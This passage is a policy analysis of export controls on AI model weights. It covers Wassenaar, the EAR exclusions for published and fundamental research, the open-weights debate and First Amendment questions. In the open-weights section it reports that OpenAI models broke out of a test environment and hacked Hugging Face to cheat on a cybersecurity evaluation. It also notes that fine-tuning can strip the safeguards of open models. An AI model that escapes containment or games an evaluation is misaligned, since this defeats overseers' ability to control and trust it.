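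Even without a veto, adding a technology to the Wassenaar lists can take up to three years, according to CSIS. The EU's own delay adds to this, so a compute threshold could be almost four generations of models old by the time it applied in Europe.

US and EU officials began discussing a "Wassenaar minus one" in January 2024, meaning cooperation without Russia. Expelling Russia is not realistic, because Wassenaar has no procedure for it and Russia would have to agree. Starting a new regime would be possible but disruptive, since many countries' laws refer to the Wassenaar lists. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are not members but have adopted similar controls, and they might not do the same for a new body. European governments also worry that China would see a new group as directed against it.

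In practice, governments have left Wassenaar in place and coordinated outside it. In September 2024 BIS introduced a licence exception for exports to countries with equivalent controls. By then, nine European countries, Japan and Australia had adopted or announced such controls. The exception covered 24 technologies, though not every country qualified for each one. Wolf calls such controls "plurilateral", because like-minded countries coordinate them outside or alongside the regimes.

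The EU did something similar in 2025, when it added a "500 series" to its dual-use list for items the regimes had not formally agreed to control. The United Kingdom had introduced national controls in March 2024 in some of the same fields, including quantum computing and semiconductors. In September 2026 the European Commission updated the EU list again to include regime decisions from 2025 and further commitments member states had accepted within Wassenaar. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) describes additions such as chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips. None of these rounds appears to have added AI models, and Wassenaar's lists have no entry for them.

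For model weights, coordination among a few countries looks more promising than a Wassenaar listing. Few countries have companies that can train the most capable models, so a small group could cover most of the suppliers outside China. The group could also revise a threshold without waiting for Russia to agree or for the next December plenary. But a buyer could still go to a Chinese developer, unless China's own controls stopped the sale.

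## Open weights, published research and free speech

Someone who wants a capable model may not need to buy one, because several Chinese developers and some American ones post their weights for anyone to download. US export rules do not apply to published material. ECCN 4E091 explicitly excluded published weights, but an older, more general rule would have exempted them anyway.

### The published exclusion

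Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the online text of the rule, unclassified technology or software counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Published material is outside the EAR altogether, not just outside one list entry. A developer could check its weights against the rule in four steps:

1. Are the weights unclassified technology or software? BIS treated weights as technology in 2025, and a commercial model is not normally a government secret.
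2. Can the public get them? Posting them on an open website is enough. Even a paid subscription will do if anyone who wants one can buy it, but a release to selected customers will not.
3. May people who download the weights pass them on? A licence that forbids this could disqualify the model. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) noted that the treatment of open-weight models would depend on their licence terms.
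4. Does an exception apply? There are two, for some encryption software and for files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm.

A developer could therefore remove a model from the controls by posting it online. The AI Diffusion Rule's security guidelines for data centres ended with a similar exemption, reproduced in AGORA, under which nothing in the guidelines was to prevent the intentional publication of weights, data or code.

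The exclusion also covers some material before its release. A researcher may send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or conference organisers, provided they intend to make it public if it is accepted. Weights are not named in the rule's list of materials, but the list ends with "some other representation of knowledge", which might include them.

BIS can narrow the exclusion by amending the regulation, as it did for firearm files in 2020. People use those files more to operate machines than to learn from them, and the same is true of most uses of model weights. BIS could write a similar exception for weights above some threshold. Supporters of open models and people who want a stricter control disagree mainly about whether it should.

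### The case for open weights and the security case

In July 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which found that open weights benefit research and competition. Independent checking is much easier with the weights, because someone who has them can look inside a model, retrain it, and repeat an experiment on exactly the same version years later. A customer of a hosted model sees only its answers, and the developer may change or withdraw the model at any time.

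Open weights also helped Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, investigate an attack in July 2026. OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the company to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards interfered because the analysis required sending them real attack commands. The company then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware. The model helped it work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and no sensitive data left the company.

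The security case starts from the same lack of outside control. NTIA acknowledged that people can remove an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning it and then distribute the altered version. Users can get around the safeguards of closed models too, but a closed-weight developer can see what its customers are doing and cut them off, which a developer that has released its weights cannot do. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, accept that open weights enable important research but stress that nobody can recall a model after its release.

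People who worry about this think the exclusion for published weights defeats the purpose of the control. Uren expected that open-weight models would soon be capable of an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and cited May 2026 research showing that their safeguards can be removed quickly.

The exclusion weakens the controls most when developers publish models nearly as capable as the best closed ones. In 2024, NTIA did not think the evidence justified restricting open weights, but it advised the government to monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting future models. It suggested monitoring closed models in particular, because their capabilities indicate what open models will probably be able to do later.

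BIS followed this advice in January 2025, citing the report when it explained why open weights would need no licence. Pressure for restrictions grew in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which ranked among the top three models on some independent indexes. A White House official accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from US models, and the Treasury Secretary said sanctions and Entity List designations were possible. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.

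Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and more than 20 other companies responded with a joint letter against a ban on open weights, and OpenAI signed days later, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The signatories asked policymakers not to equate distillation with unlawful misappropriation. Some signatories have a clear commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips for running open models and Hugging Face hosts the models. That does not make their argument wrong, and closed-weight companies have the opposite interest. Uren cites a source close to the administration who said that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months.

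The White House has since finalised a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models. According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, it did not plan to publish the framework, which reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Tech Policy Press objected to this kind of exemption but also called a ban on open models a terrible idea. It argued that developers of both open and closed models should reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

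That position is more convincing than a blanket licence requirement. Requiring a licence for every foreign recipient would force developers to check who was downloading a model. Just Security points out that this would end open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (Schiffer, 2026) adds that restricting American open models would push users towards Chinese ones. But these arguments are weaker against a narrow rule for an exceptionally dangerous model with no open equivalent, because there is no Chinese substitute yet and a delay could give defenders time to prepare.

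### How open models would have shrunk the control

ECCN 4E091 also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so each more powerful open-weight model could have removed some closed models from the control. How soon that happened would have depended on how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones.

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure. According to Uren, the institute examined Chinese models released in mid-April, and Kimi K3 appears to be a significant advance over them. The lag may therefore have shortened.

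Suppose a company releases a leading closed model in January and open models stay four to seven months behind. An open model would match it on some measures in about May and on others in August. If the company released a better model every two months, about six of its models would be under control at any time with a twelve-month lag, but only about two with a four-month lag. US export licences generally last four years, so a licence for the January model could remain valid for more than three years after it was no longer needed.

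These lags are based on what models can do, whereas the rule compared models by training compute. They therefore show how quickly the reason for a control can disappear, but not exactly when the rule would have stopped controlling a particular model.

Open models can also catch up on some tasks sooner than on others. The rule referred to widely used benchmarks, so an open model that did well on general tasks could have ended the controls on a closed model that was still much better at hacking. If open models took four months to catch up on general tasks and seven to catch up on hacking, the controls on that closed model would end three months too early. A separate test for dangerous capabilities would help, but it would bring back the difficulty of agreeing on benchmarks that developers cannot game.

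The exclusion did not depend on where the best open model came from, so Chinese developers could have narrowed the American control by publishing better open models. If the Chinese government stopped them from publishing new ones, the control would cover new closed models for longer.

A control on closed weights can still be useful, because weights may be most worth stealing before a model's release. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was already testing a model more capable than its best public one. But one of BIS's reasons for the control was to give the government time to study a new generation of models, and four to seven months is not long for that. It also leaves less time for NTIA's early warning system to give a warning.

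### Universities and the fundamental research exclusion

A further exemption can cover academic work before it is published. Under BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the results of research in science, engineering or mathematics are outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them. The field must be one in which people ordinarily publish and share such results, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the intention to publish is enough, so a journal does not have to accept the work.

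The exclusion still applies if a sponsor checks that a paper does not reveal confidential information it supplied, or if a university briefly delays publication to protect a patent. It no longer applies if the sponsor can stop the researchers from publishing their own results, but it can apply again once all such restrictions have ended.

The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California tells its researchers that a project also loses the exclusion if they accept citizenship limits on who may join it. A professor who keeps foreign students off a project as a precaution could therefore bring the work under the export rules.

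Wassenaar's exemption for "basic scientific research" instead covers only work without a specific practical aim. A university team that trains a model to find tumours in scans, and plans to publish everything, could meet the US test but fail Wassenaar's. Once the team published the model, Wassenaar's separate public-domain exemption would generally apply. A theorist who kept a result secret might meet Wassenaar's test but would lose the US exclusion.

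If a list entry like ECCN 4E091 covered a model that an American university laboratory was training and intended to release in full, the laboratory's doctoral students from India and Brazil could still handle the weights throughout the project. The results of fundamental research are outside the EAR even before publication, and after the release the exclusion for published material also covers the weights.

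The laboratory then trains a second model and finds that it gives useful help with dangerous biology. The researchers publish a paper but decide to withhold the weights. The paper remains free of control, but the decision makes the weights subject to the EAR, and giving the students access becomes a deemed export. The 2025 exemption for company staff probably would not have covered doctoral students. By being careful, the researchers would thus have taken on a legal burden that they could have avoided by releasing the dangerous weights.

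In the third case, a company lends the laboratory the weights of a closed model under a confidentiality contract so that the researchers can test its safeguards. The fundamental research exclusion covers the results of research, not controlled technology supplied for it. The students may therefore need licences to handle the company's weights, even if the laboratory is free to publish everything it finds. Their findings can still qualify for the exclusion, as long as the company reviews the paper only to remove its own confidential information. A contract that let the company block an embarrassing result would put the findings under the EAR too.

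Few university models would have come near the 2025 threshold of 10^26 operations. To reach it in a year, a university would have needed about 7,900 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second. According to WilmerHale, BIS did not believe that any existing model had reached the threshold when it issued the rule.

This is a good answer to the fear that ECCN 4E091 would have restricted ordinary academic training. It does not help the laboratory in the third case, which works with a model that somebody else trained. It would also be a weaker answer if a future control were based on dangerous capabilities, because a university can afford to train a small, specialised biology model.

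### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

Requiring a licence before publishing weights would raise a free speech question under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. American courts considered a similar question in the 1990s, when the government controlled exports of encryption software.

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle and wanted to share it. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, the State Department refused him permission to share either the source code or the academic paper describing the algorithm. Bernstein sued, and a federal district court held that the paper and the code were both speech. It ruled that the restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that it stopped speech in advance. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear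 the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course. Officials let him export a printed book chapter containing code but said the electronic version would need a licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that judges must still consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

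Source code is easier to defend as speech than weights are. A programmer can read the encryption program Snuffle and learn how it works, whereas a file of a trillion numbers means almost nothing to a reader. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that because weights generally express nothing, the government may restrict their transfer on the grounds of the dangerous things they enable. Courts have upheld such restrictions even on source code.

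Another essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a strong claim to protection because they are models of expressive activity, or "pure speech". If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. According to the essay, lawmakers can still regulate AI systems if they are precise about what they regulate.

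The argument from function looks stronger when a licence requirement targets a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. But weights have some meaning to readers, since some researchers study them to learn how models work. The government would find it much harder to restrict a paper that explains how to train a capable model. Such a paper is ordinary scientific speech, like Bernstein's, even if it contains the know-how a foreign competitor most wants.

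*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court required protections of this kind for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and a court had to be able to review the decision promptly.

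Current export law falls far short of this. Lutnick's June 2026 letter took effect at once and set no public standard for Anthropic to meet. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts BIS's decisions from the general statute on court review of federal agencies, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. Prompt review would matter especially for weights. If open models are four months behind, a six-month case could end after the restriction has lost its purpose, and a developer that won would already have lost its lead.

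### Controls that still work after publication

Even if a licensing regime were constitutional, it would not control weights that are already public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after release, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

Chips are the obvious candidate for controls, because a downloaded model is useless without hardware to run it. A two-terabyte model with a trillion parameters needs at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces that to seven. A foreign government that wants to serve such a model to millions of people needs far more, and chip controls can make that slower and more expensive. They are much less likely to stop a criminal group that can rent seven chips for a few days.

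The government can also act against the developer. Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy American chips for its next model, but would not remove Kimi K3 from the computers of people who had already downloaded it. The listing alone would not forbid Americans to download the weights either, because it restricts exports to the company, not what the company gives away.
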